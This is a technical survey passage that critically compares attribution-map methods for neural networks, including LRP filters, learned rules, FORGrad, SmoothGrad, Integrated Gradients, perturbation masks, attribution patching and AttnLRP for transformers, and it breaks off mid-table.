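In *Enhancing the Extraction of Interpretable Information for Ischemic Stroke Imaging*, Tjoa, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained 3D U-Nets, which label each point of a scan, to outline stroke lesions in brain scans from 43 patients. LRP with only positive weights produced maps in which a few isolated spikes hid everything else. Rectified Gradient treats small contributions as noise, but the researchers suspected that these large spikes were errors that had reinforced one another from layer to layer.

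They divided the relevance in each layer by its largest absolute value, applied a filter with limit α and restored the original scale. There were two kinds of filter:

- The **pass filter** sets every value larger than α, in absolute terms, to zero.
- The **clamp filter** reduces such values to α and keeps their sign.

For example, relevances of 0.1, 0.3 and 10 become 0.1, 0.3 and 0 under a pass filter with α = 0.2. The clamp filter gives 0.1, 0.3 and 2.

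After filtering, the maps showed the area of the brain instead of a few points. In the networks with the lowest resolution, a pass filter with α = 0.2 raised the fraction of the scan's bright area that the map covered from 0.008 to 0.259 on average. Clamp filters improved this coverage more clearly. Doing the reverse and removing only the values below 5 per cent of the maximum reduced coverage almost to zero.

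Coverage is a poor test of an attribution map, because a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. A copy of the scan would also score well, though it contains no information about the network. Tjoa and colleagues call coverage only a first indicator and say that judging the maps properly would take more medical knowledge. They show the improvement for scans on which the network outlined the lesion well, since a clearer explanation of a bad outline would mean little. The study therefore shows that the filters remove spikes, but not that the remaining relevance is evidence for the lesion.

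### Why an error spreads, and when a spike is not an error

In *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) filter relevance at every layer because a convolutional neuron with the wrong relevance passes the error to every position it receives input from. With 3-by-3 kernels, one faulty position can affect 9 positions in the layer below and 25 in the next. A filter applied only to the final map would have to correct this whole area.

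They also derive a limit on the error. Suppose a fraction p of the positions in a layer have large errors, and let m be the average size of the correct relevance. Without a filter, the error at those positions has no upper limit, because ReLU outputs have none. Clamping limits their contribution to the layer's average error to p(m + α), and setting them to zero limits it to p·m. Both limits depend on the assumptions that a correct map exists and that size alone separates errors from correct values. If the threshold α is too low, the filter also treats correct values as errors.

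The paper then tests whether spikes are errors, using four networks trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. Two were small and two resembled AlexNet, an older image classifier. In each pair, one network received the original images and the other received enlarged ones. The paper measures how spiky each layer's relevance was by dividing the average relevance above a threshold by the average below it. If spikes were errors, this ratio should fall as training improved the network. It fell in one AlexNet-like network, rose slightly in the other and rose clearly in both small networks.

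Tjoa and Guan conclude that spikes can carry useful information and that their earlier explanation may apply only to the 3D U-Net. For the small networks, they therefore used an amplifying filter, which doubles values above 50 or 70 per cent of the maximum. In their examples, the speckle around the digits became fainter by comparison.

The result is a good reason not to clip spikes automatically, but it does not show that amplification is correct, because a more accurate network could still produce spiky errors in its backward pass. The researchers estimated the maps' errors by eye, using a cleaned version of one of their own amplified maps as the correct answer. One of their estimates is 0.015 in the paper but 0.15 in its supplement. They argue that the field needs maps with known correct answers. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) provides such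 maps for simple artificial shapes in ten classes and uses them to compare nine methods.

### Rules learned for each image

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, let an optimiser choose the filter. They leave the network's weights unchanged and replace the backward rule at its activation functions with adjustable parameters. For each image, the method repeats four steps:

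1. Run the image through the network and record the score for the chosen class.
2. Run the backward pass with the current parameters and multiply the result by the input to obtain a map.
3. Make one copy of the image that hides the highest-scoring pixels and another that hides the lowest-scoring ones.
4. Run both copies through the network and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss.

If F is the class score, the loss is

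[F(highest hidden) − F(image)] + [F(image) − F(lowest hidden)] + λ · (amount hidden)

The loss therefore rewards a map when hiding its highest-scoring pixels lowers the network's score and hiding its lowest-scoring pixels raises it. The last term keeps the hidden areas small. No term in the loss measures whether the pixels are associated with the class, or whether the network computes its score the same way when part of the image is hidden.

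On the photographic datasets, these maps gave the best results when the researchers deleted up to 5 per cent of the pixels in order of importance. This is unsurprising because the loss rewards almost the same thing. Retraining is a more independent test. After the researchers replaced the highest-ranked 90 per cent of pixels in the CIFAR-10 images, a retrained network reached 50.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.5 per cent for the next-best ranking.

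The main version has one parameter for each neuron it controls. For VGG-16, this is about 13 million parameters, all fitted to one image in about three seconds. With so many parameters, the method could produce a map that has little to do with the network. When Yang and colleagues used ordinary convolutions as the adjustable part, the maps became meaningless. They attribute this to too large a change in the gradients.

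### Recent evidence on optimised maps

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that maps optimised for the output can score well through routes in the network other than those that supported the original prediction. They optimised maps directly for the insertion test, which adds pixels in order of importance and averages the probability of the class. On VGG-16, these maps scored 0.729, compared with 0.487 for the best existing method. But when the internal features that had supported the original prediction were switched off, the optimised maps kept 79 per cent of their score, while the existing methods kept about 36 to 42 per cent. The procedure could also make a black image produce the requested class in at least 93 per cent of cases on convolutional networks.

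Their remedy, ClipGrad, filters gradients at each layer during optimisation, setting a gradient to zero if following it would move a neuron further from its activation on the original image. On VGG-16, the stricter version reduced the success rate with black images from 94.7 to 0.1 per cent and still scored 0.512 for insertion. The study did not test Yang and colleagues' method, but that method's loss also depends only on outputs, so the black-image test would be a sensible check.

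*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) tunes a few settings instead of millions, using 64 images to search for the best αβ values in each layer of VGG-16. When the search optimised for faithfulness, the maps highlighted broad regions, but when it optimised for sparseness, they traced the edges of objects. The paper reports that faithfulness rose from 0.086 for the basic rule to 1.46. However, it defines the measure as a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, so the size of the gain is unclear.

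*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses measured faithfulness to select a combination of LRP rules for each of three models of gene activity. It ranks genes on one set of cells and tests the ranking by masking genes in another set, which makes it harder for a rule to score well by fitting individual inputs.

### Choosing between the three methods

None of the three methods conserves relevance, so users can no longer detect mistakes in the backward pass by adding up the relevance in the finished map. The methods differ in what the user has to decide and what the filter can remove.

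| Method | What the user must choose | What can be lost | Is a known correct map needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient | The percentile, and whether to multiply by the input | Evidence against the class, weak evidence for it, and pixels with a value of zero | Not to run it, but the percentile is otherwise a matter of judgement |
| Amplitude filters | Whether to remove, clamp or amplify, the limit α, and the layers | Strong evidence when clipping; weak evidence when amplifying | In practice yes, to find out whether spikes are errors |
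| Learned rules | The loss, the way of hiding pixels, and the form of the adjustable rule | Evidence that the network can replace from elsewhere in the image | No, because the network's own output guides the search |

The choice matters most when a distractor is present. In the earlier glare example, the contributions were 2 and −2 from the glare and 0.5 from the object. Rectified Gradient with τ = 0 keeps the 2 and the 0.5, and a stricter threshold keeps only the 2, which comes from the glare. A pass filter with α = 0.4 correctly keeps only the object, but if the object contributed 8, the same filter would remove it and keep the glare. Hiding the first and second neurons' pixels changes the output most, so the learned rules' loss favours high scores for the first neuron's pixels and low scores for the second's. The resulting map is much the same as the one from gradient×input.

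## Averaging, filtering and perturbation as alternatives

The previous methods filter relevance at every layer, so they have to separate evidence from noise each time. Simpler alternatives leave the propagation rules alone and filter the finished gradient, average many gradients, or alter the image and measure how the output changes. These can remove noise that comes from the architecture, but they are much less effective against distractors.

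### How pooling and striding roughen the gradient

The chequerboard described earlier arises because max-pooling passes the whole gradient to one pixel in each block. If a block of four pixels receives a gradient of 4, one pixel gets 4 and the other three get 0, whereas average-pooling would give each pixel 1.

Striding, in which a layer's window moves several pixels at a time, can have a similar effect. If a window three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. The gradient at every second pixel is then a sum of twice as many terms as the gradient at the pixels in between, whatever the picture contains.

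Muzellec and colleagues found that replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made the gradient smoother in VGG-16 as well. In the original VGG-16, the convolutions smoothed the gradient and each max-pooling step roughened it again. Moving the pooling window one pixel at a time instead of two also helped, while moving it four pixels at a time made little difference. Some fine-grained content remained in ResNet50 even with average-pooling, and the researchers suspect striding causes it.

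Replacing the pooling layers shows where the noise comes from, but it creates a different network, so it can't clean up the attribution maps of a classifier already in use.

### Filtering out fine detail with FORGrad

FORGrad, which Muzellec and colleagues developed for existing networks, removes the finest detail from the gradient in four steps:

1. Run the ordinary backward pass to obtain the gradient of the class score.
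2. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves, from broad to fine.
3. Remove all waves finer than a cut-off and transform the rest back into an image.
4. Use the result in place of the gradient, for example by multiplying it by the input.

Removing the finest wave from a row of gradients 4, 0, 4, 0 leaves 2, 2, 2, 2. The filter removes fine detail whether it is an artefact or evidence. In the earlier glare example, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. If the pixels are neighbours, the same filter turns both values into 0, so the object disappears from the map along with the glare.

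The researchers choose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method. They try a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keep the one with the highest average faithfulness. They measure faithfulness as the insertion score described earlier minus the deletion score, which is the equivalent for removing pixels instead of adding them.

The table shows the results for ResNet50 on 1,280 other photographs. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. RISE hides random parts of the image and needs no gradient.

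| Method | Faithfulness without filter | Faithfulness with filter | Seconds per 100 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Gradient×input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

Filtering the gradient brought SmoothGrad close to RISE with about a thirteenth of the computation, but it did not improve VarGrad. Filtering the finished map instead helped less for most methods. SmoothGrad, for example, reached only 0.32.

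The researchers tested on new photographs, but they had tuned the cut-off to maximise the same measure they report. On a second measure, which correlates the attribution of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, the plain gradient's score fell from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this measure favours fine detail, since random speckle scored 0.31 and random smooth blobs only 0.14.

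A control experiment suggests that part of the gain comes from the insertion test itself. With missing pixels filled with random noise instead of a constant value, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score, where lower is better, rose slightly from 0.08 to 0.09. Filtering improved the deletion score of only one of the seven gradient methods, Integrated Gradients. With a smooth map, the insertion test adds connected patches of the picture, which may be easier to classify than scattered pixels even if the map ranks the evidence no better. SmoothGrad's total gain also shrank in this control, from 0.14 to 0.03.

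The filter had a weaker effect on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. The plain gradient's faithfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.10 and gradient×input's stayed at 0.16, although SmoothGrad's rose from 0.11 to 0.17. On ConvNeXt, the filter reduced the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. The tuning can choose not to filter at all, so this result shows that a cut-off that works on one set of images can reduce faithfulness on another.

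### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of n copies of the image x, each with different random noise ε added:

map = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Here f is the class score. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the standard deviation of the noise is usually 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values.

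The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score, so SmoothGrad describes a blurred version of the network's function, without its small bumps. If two pixels in a pooling block have nearly equal values, max pooling selects each in about half the noisy copies, and the average gives both of them some of the gradient. Averaging doesn't remove patterns caused by striding, because they depend only on the pixel grid. This may be one reason FORGrad still improved SmoothGrad.

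*SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that averaging also made the maps of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation look more coherent. Training a network on noisy images had a similar effect, and the two effects were additive. Other versions average LRP maps, as in the tests of the γ rule, or use rotated copies of the image. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image.

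Averaging also introduces a new error, because the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of real images. About half of the noisy copies of a black pixel fall below black, where the network has had no training. If the noise is 15 per cent of the range, a mid-grey pixel leaves the range in fewer than one copy in a thousand. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls this error inherent noise and reports that almost every SmoothGrad map contains it, in a proportion as high as 12.62 per cent. To address it, the paper adapts the sampling to the image.

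SmoothGrad does not remove a distractor from the attribution when the network cancels it. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1) for every noisy copy of the input, so averaging doesn't change it. Multiplying it by the input still gives 2.5 and −2 in the glare example.

### Averaging along a path

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′, often a black image, to the actual input x:

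IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input helps when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. For a pixel with a value of 2, the gradient is zero, so gradient×input gives zero even though the pixel produced the whole score. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

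*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that the attributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′) if the network is differentiable everywhere. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites 20 to 300 steps as enough to come within 5 per cent, and calls the choice of reference an open question. With a black reference, for example, every black pixel gets a score of zero because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero.

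Integrated Gradients follows from a set of axioms. One is that two networks with identical outputs for every input must have identical attributions, however their layers are arranged. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, says that the axioms rule out artefacts of the attribution method but not those of the data or the network. Chequerboard gradients therefore remain, except where they average out along the path, and so do cancelled distractors. In the glare example the gradient is the same at every point on the path, so Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives 2.5 and −2, the same as gradient×input.

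### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, limit the influence of erratic gradients on the path. Their method, ERIG, measures how much the output changes at each step and divides that change among the pixels by the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. The weights are positive and add up to one. A small temperature τ gives nearly everything to the pixels with the largest gradients, while a large τ spreads the change almost evenly. The formula comes from choosing the most even weights that still keep the weighted average of gᵢ² above a set level. The researchers also prove that the effect of unstable weights on the map has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

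They compared ERIG with five other methods on six image classifiers, with τ about 3. The table shows the results for ResNet101. IDGI is an earlier method that divides each change in proportion to gᵢ². Insertion works as in the FORGrad tests, and overlap measures how well the map matches the object's outline. Instability is the largest relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image.

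| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Noise score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 30.3 | 6.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 102.3 | 10.1 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 18.7 | 9.4 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 1.1 | 16.8 |

ERIG's advantage in faithfulness over the next-best method was negligible, averaging 0.44 per cent across all six networks. Its overlap with the object was 28 per cent better on average. The paper also reports that ERIG is about 55 times as stable as the next-best method, but two of the three stability measures depend on the overall size of the scores. On the third, which adjusts for size, ERIG was 1.4 to 13 times as stable.

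To calculate the noise score, Myana and colleagues slide this filter over the attribution map:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |

The response is zero where the map is flat or slopes evenly, and large at isolated spikes and chequerboards. The average squared response, divided by 36, estimates the variance of the noise. The noise score is minus the base-10 logarithm of this variance, so a map that scores one point higher has a tenth of the estimated noise variance.

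This score also depends on the size of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 would raise it by 6 without changing the pattern. Dividing by about 2,200 would raise it by 6.7, which is ERIG's lead over SmoothGrad on ResNet101. ERIG's positive weights keep its attributions small, so the lead does not show how much cleaner the pattern is. The score also keeps rising as τ increases, even though the map approaches a uniform grey that contains no information. Myana and colleagues themselves say the score should be used alongside measures of faithfulness and localisation.

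In the glare example, the squared gradients are equal, so ERIG splits the score of 0.5 into 0.25 for each pixel. This removes the large opposite values, but the pixel that contains only glare now looks like evidence for the class. A variant that restores the sign of each gradient would give 0.25 and −0.25. On ResNet101, this variant raised the overlap with the object from 0.16 to 0.25 but lowered the insertion score, which measures faithfulness, from 0.49 to 0.31.

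### Altering the image instead

Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and measure the change in the output, so noise from the backward pass cannot enter the map directly. The simplest, occlusion, hides one region at a time and can miss evidence that depends on several regions together. RISE hides many regions at once, but methods of this kind typically need thousands of network runs per map.

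Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest deletion that removes the network's evidence for a class. Their mask m has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel, and an optimiser minimises

λ · Σ(1 − m) + f(image after deletion)

where f is the probability of the class. The optimiser does use gradients, over about 300 rounds, but the resulting map is the mask and not the gradient itself.

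The search for a mask that lowers the network's score can exploit quirks of the network instead of hiding evidence. In a photograph of a cup, one mask added intricate swirls along the rim. In a photograph of a pole, another left the pole in place and added sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky. Both masks lowered the score, but they reveal little about how the network classifies ordinary photographs. Replacing pixels with noise or a constant colour made it easier to exploit these quirks than blurring did, because replacement can create sharp contrasts.

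Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by making the masks too simple to exploit these quirks. During the search, they shifted the mask randomly by up to a few pixels, penalised abrupt changes within it, and enlarged it from a 28 by 28 grid. To check the finished masks, they smoothed them further and used them to alter 5,000 photographs with blurring, noise or a constant colour. All three quickly lowered the class score, which suggests that most masks covered real evidence. However, the method failed to mark very small objects.

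The masks could also reveal unexpected evidence. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce, apparently because many training photographs with that label contain spoons.

### Rebuilding the hidden part

Simpler masks still create images unlike the training data, which can make an uninformative feature appear essential. In an example from *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023), only the first of two features distinguishes the classes, but setting the second to zero moves the data into a region where the classifier's boundary is arbitrary, so accuracy collapses.

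Training a new classifier on masked images avoids this problem, but if the classifier learns together with the method that chooses the masks, the mask's position can encode the answer. One such system reached 72 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits from a single visible pixel in an irrelevant part of the image, because the pixel's position indicated the digit regardless of its value.

DoRaR trains one model to rebuild a whole image from the selected features and another to rebuild it from the rest. Both images go to the original classifier, and the feature selector learns to make the first easy to classify and the second hard. Random values from the training data fill the gaps, which makes the shape of the mask harder to detect.

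When DoRaR selected about half of each handwritten digit image, the classifier was 89 per cent accurate on images rebuilt from the selected parts and 13 per cent accurate on those rebuilt from the rest. For Real-X, a competing method, the figures were 89 and 73 per cent, so the parts it did not select still contained much more of the evidence. This comparison favours DoRaR because DoRaR is trained for almost the same test. The rebuilding models are also trained to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, so some of the accuracy may come from what they add.

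For a test with a known answer, Qin and colleagues altered 16 consecutive points in half of 2,437 recordings of mouse movements. A classifier learned to detect the alteration with 99.8 per cent accuracy. The percentage of selected features that fell on the altered points was:

| Method | Selected features on the altered points |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 79.2% |
| DoRaR | 76.5% |
| Plain gradient | 32.7% |
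| LIME | 21.0% |
| VIBI | 0% |

VIBI trains its own classifier, which was 97 per cent accurate, but VIBI scored zero, so the classifier's accuracy came entirely from the mask code. SmoothGrad did slightly better than DoRaR, although it had been among the worst methods on the digits, where there was no correct answer to check against. It took 29 seconds for 100 digits, compared with 0.2 for DoRaR. The movement data contained only one kind of alteration, so the result may not hold for photographs, but it shows that simple averaging can find the evidence at least as well as a more elaborate remedy for artefacts.

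### Errors that arise in later layers

Researchers who study language models often need scores for internal components, such as attention heads, instead of input features. Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation a with the value a + δ from another input and recording the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying each component's gradient by its δ.

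The estimate can be wrong even if the component is simple. Suppose a component outputs 1 and a later layer squares it. Changing the 1 to 2 raises the later layer's output from 1 to 4, an increase of 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts an increase of 2. The error of 1 comes from the later layer, so examining the component alone would not reveal it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to this kind of response in later layers. They add a second-order term to the estimate:

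change in output ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. In the example, the extra term is ½ · 2 · 1² = 1, which makes the estimate exact. A second backward pass gives this term without computing all of H.

A local version of the correction used only the curvature of the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the local value. Correcting with the local value gave errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

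The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, and the fact task tests factual recall. The five-step version divides δ into five parts and applies the correction at each. GIM is an earlier method that corrects gradients locally.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | GIM |
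|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

The single-step correction made results on Pythia worse because δ was too large for a second-order estimate, so the correction overshot. Using five steps fixed the overshoot but left most of the error. Gains on factual recall were also small, so the curvature of later layers at the starting point does not explain every failure. GIM did worse than no correction on most tasks, though it was designed for a different purpose, scoring the connections between components.

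The second-order term also helps identify which estimates need correcting. Zhang and Wang divide its absolute value by that of the first estimate and flag components where the ratio is high. On Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates with errors above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had errors that large. On GPT-2, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28 per cent of the computation.

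The method does not transfer directly to simple image classifiers. In a network of linear, ReLU and max-pooling layers, the class score is a piecewise linear function of the input, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the extra term adds nothing. The five-step version would then only average the gradients along the path, much like Integrated Gradients.

The findings nevertheless weaken the case for correcting a backward pass one layer at a time. The γ rule, for example, adjusts a neuron's relevance using only the contributions to that neuron. The relevance the neuron receives from later layers reflects how those layers behave on the current input, but not how they would respond if the feature changed. Zhang and Wang did not test this on LRP, and they left out an LRP-based patching method because it scores components at a different level of detail. The PatternNet experiments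 are more direct evidence, because the linear estimator separated signal from distractor well at individual neurons but produced worse maps than no correction. A layer-by-layer correction therefore needs testing against the whole network's output, even if it is exactly right for each neuron.

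## Correcting attributions in transformers

Most of the propagation rules described so far assume a network of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling layers. A transformer also multiplies activations together and divides them by their standard deviation, and an ordinary backward pass handles both steps badly. Some remedies add tokens to the network, while others change the LRP rules or leave out part of the derivative. The main disagreement is whether relevance should flow through the attention weights or the backward pass should treat them as fixed.

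### Patches, attention and normalisation

In a vision transformer, a linear layer turns each patch, often 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token. In a language model, each token represents a word or part of one. The network then mixes the tokens through attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, and the network computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so every output in O is a weighted average of the values.

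All of these steps can distort a backward pass. The patches share one set of embedding weights, so the gradient in every patch is a mixture of the same fixed pixel patterns. The mixture changes abruptly at the patch borders, which produces a grid. Both factors in the product AV depend on the input, and applying the basic LRP rule to each counts the relevance twice. When one attention weight is close to 1, the softmax derivative is close to zero, so almost no gradient passes back to the scores behind that weight. Layer normalisation makes gradient×input sum to almost zero, as the conservation check showed.

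Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, so it needs no backward pass. However, it gives only one score per patch, does not account for the rest of the network and produces the same map for every class.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Maps based on attention weights often have bright spots on empty sky or plain walls. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these spots to unusual tokens. In several large image transformers, about 2 per cent of the tokens had roughly ten times the norm, or overall size, of the others. These unusual tokens tended to appear where a patch looked much like its neighbours. Simple classifiers recovered less about the patch's position and pixels from them than from ordinary tokens, but more about the content of the whole image. The network apparently reuses the tokens of redundant patches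 to store information about the whole image.

A bright spot of this kind correctly shows that later layers use the token, but it is an artefact if a reader takes it to mean that the evidence lies in the pixels underneath. A map that stops at a late layer assigns the token's score to its original patch, although attention may have moved information into the token from other parts of the image. A backward pass that continues to the pixels can assign the relevance to those parts, provided its rules for attention are sound.

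Registers address the artefacts within the network itself. They are a few extra tokens that do not correspond to any patch, and the network discards them at the end. When Darcet and colleagues trained networks with registers, the networks used them for storage, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and the attention maps became smoother.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that a small set of neurons creates the high-norm tokens. Their method requires no retraining. While the network runs, it moves these neurons' activations from the patches to an extra, untrained token, which has a similar effect to trained registers.

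Both kinds of register change the network, so the new attribution map explains the changed network. If the original classifier is already in use, users need to compare its predictions with those of the changed one. Registers do not change the patch embedding or the normalisation, so they should not be expected to remove grid patterns or restore conservation.

### Two ways to propagate relevance through attention

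*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives separate LRP rules for each of the problematic operations. For normalisation, it treats the standard deviation as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged. If it instead approximated the normalisation by its derivative at the current input, the constant term of that approximation would absorb almost all the relevance. Like AttnLRP, the correction in the OLMo-3 case used a fixed gain.

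For a matrix product, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, the attention weights receive

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ Rⱼₚ / 2Oⱼₚ

Here j is the token that receives the output, i is the token it attends to and p is an entry of the value vector. The values receive the same terms, summed over j instead of p. The factor of 2 prevents the double counting.

The relevance of the attention weights then passes through the softmax to the scores zᵢ:

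R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σₖ R(Aₖ))

The product rule divides the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

A simpler alternative, from *XAI for Transformers*, treats the attention weights as constants. All the relevance goes to the values, in proportion to AⱼᵢVᵢₚ, and none to the queries and keys. We can call this the value-only rule.

Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. With a relevance of 5, the two rules give:

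| Rule | First value | Second value | Attention scores | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 2.91 |

The −0.41 belongs to the first token's score. That token's value of 4 is below the average of 5, so paying it more attention would lower the output. AttnLRP captures this effect, but more than half of the relevance disappears in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by pointing out that a softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. They treat this default output as a bias and assign the absorbed relevance to it.

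Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can produce extremely large values, because if a score of zero receives relevance, the next propagation step divides by that zero. Two earlier rules with this problem produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵ in the language model LLaMa 2-7b, while those from AttnLRP and the value-only rule stayed between −4 and 4.

### The evidence for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues argue that ignoring the queries and keys makes the value-only rule less faithful. To test this, they deleted pixels or words in the two orders described earlier and measured the area between the two curves. They used 3,200 photographs and 4,000 samples from each text dataset. For question answering, they instead measured how often the highest-scoring word belonged to the correct answer in the text.

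| Model and task | Measure | Value-only | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, photographs | Area between curves | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | Area between curves | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word | Area between curves | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Top word correct | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | Top word correct | 0.91 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP did better in every row, but the softmax rule accounts for only part of the gain. LLaMa 2 and Mixtral also multiply activations together in their feed-forward layers, and Mixtral uses another softmax to choose between groups of these layers. Changing only the attention rules raised the film review score from 1.72 to 2.09, and changing the feed-forward rules as well raised it to 2.50. On Mixtral, the attention rules raised the share of correct top words from 0.50 to 0.70, and the other two changes contributed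 the rest. Slightly more than half of the improvement on these two tasks therefore came from the changes outside attention.

On the image transformer, the choice of attention rule hardly mattered. The value-only rule scored 2.53 with the ε rule in the linear layers and 6.06 with the γ rule in the linear layers outside attention. Gradient×input scored 0.80 and SmoothGrad −0.04, no better than a random order. A search found that the best settings were a γ of 0.25 for the patch embedding and 0.05 for the other linear layers outside attention, with the ε rule inside attention. Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need different values. They also recommend skipping the softmax in image transformers when computation is limited, so they accept the value-only treatment of attention there.

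### The case against AttnLRP

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove that AttnLRP can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. Their example is the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. Equal splitting gives:

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
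| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The number multiplied last receives half of the total, and the other two share the remaining half. Setting any of the three to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so all three have the same leave-one-out score, which measures the change in output when one feature is removed.

The researchers then tested attention without a softmax, where a program can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). They built two networks with the same weights and different orders of multiplication, and trained them to classify small images of handwritten digits with about 85 per cent accuracy. The two networks' AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so a map can be independent of the order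 of multiplication and still be inaccurate.

This proof applies less directly to ordinary transformers because the softmax between the two products prevents them from being regrouped. The example still shows that equal splitting is a convention. The ambiguity resembles the problem with batch normalisation, where the result also depended on how a computation was divided into layers, but here merging layers does not remove it.

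For ordinary attention, You and colleagues compared the two rules on BERT-base, a language model from 2018, using short sentences from SST and longer film reviews from IMDB. They masked one token at a time to obtain leave-one-out scores. They also deleted text in order of relevance, as Achtibat and colleagues had done.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
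|---|---|---|---|---|
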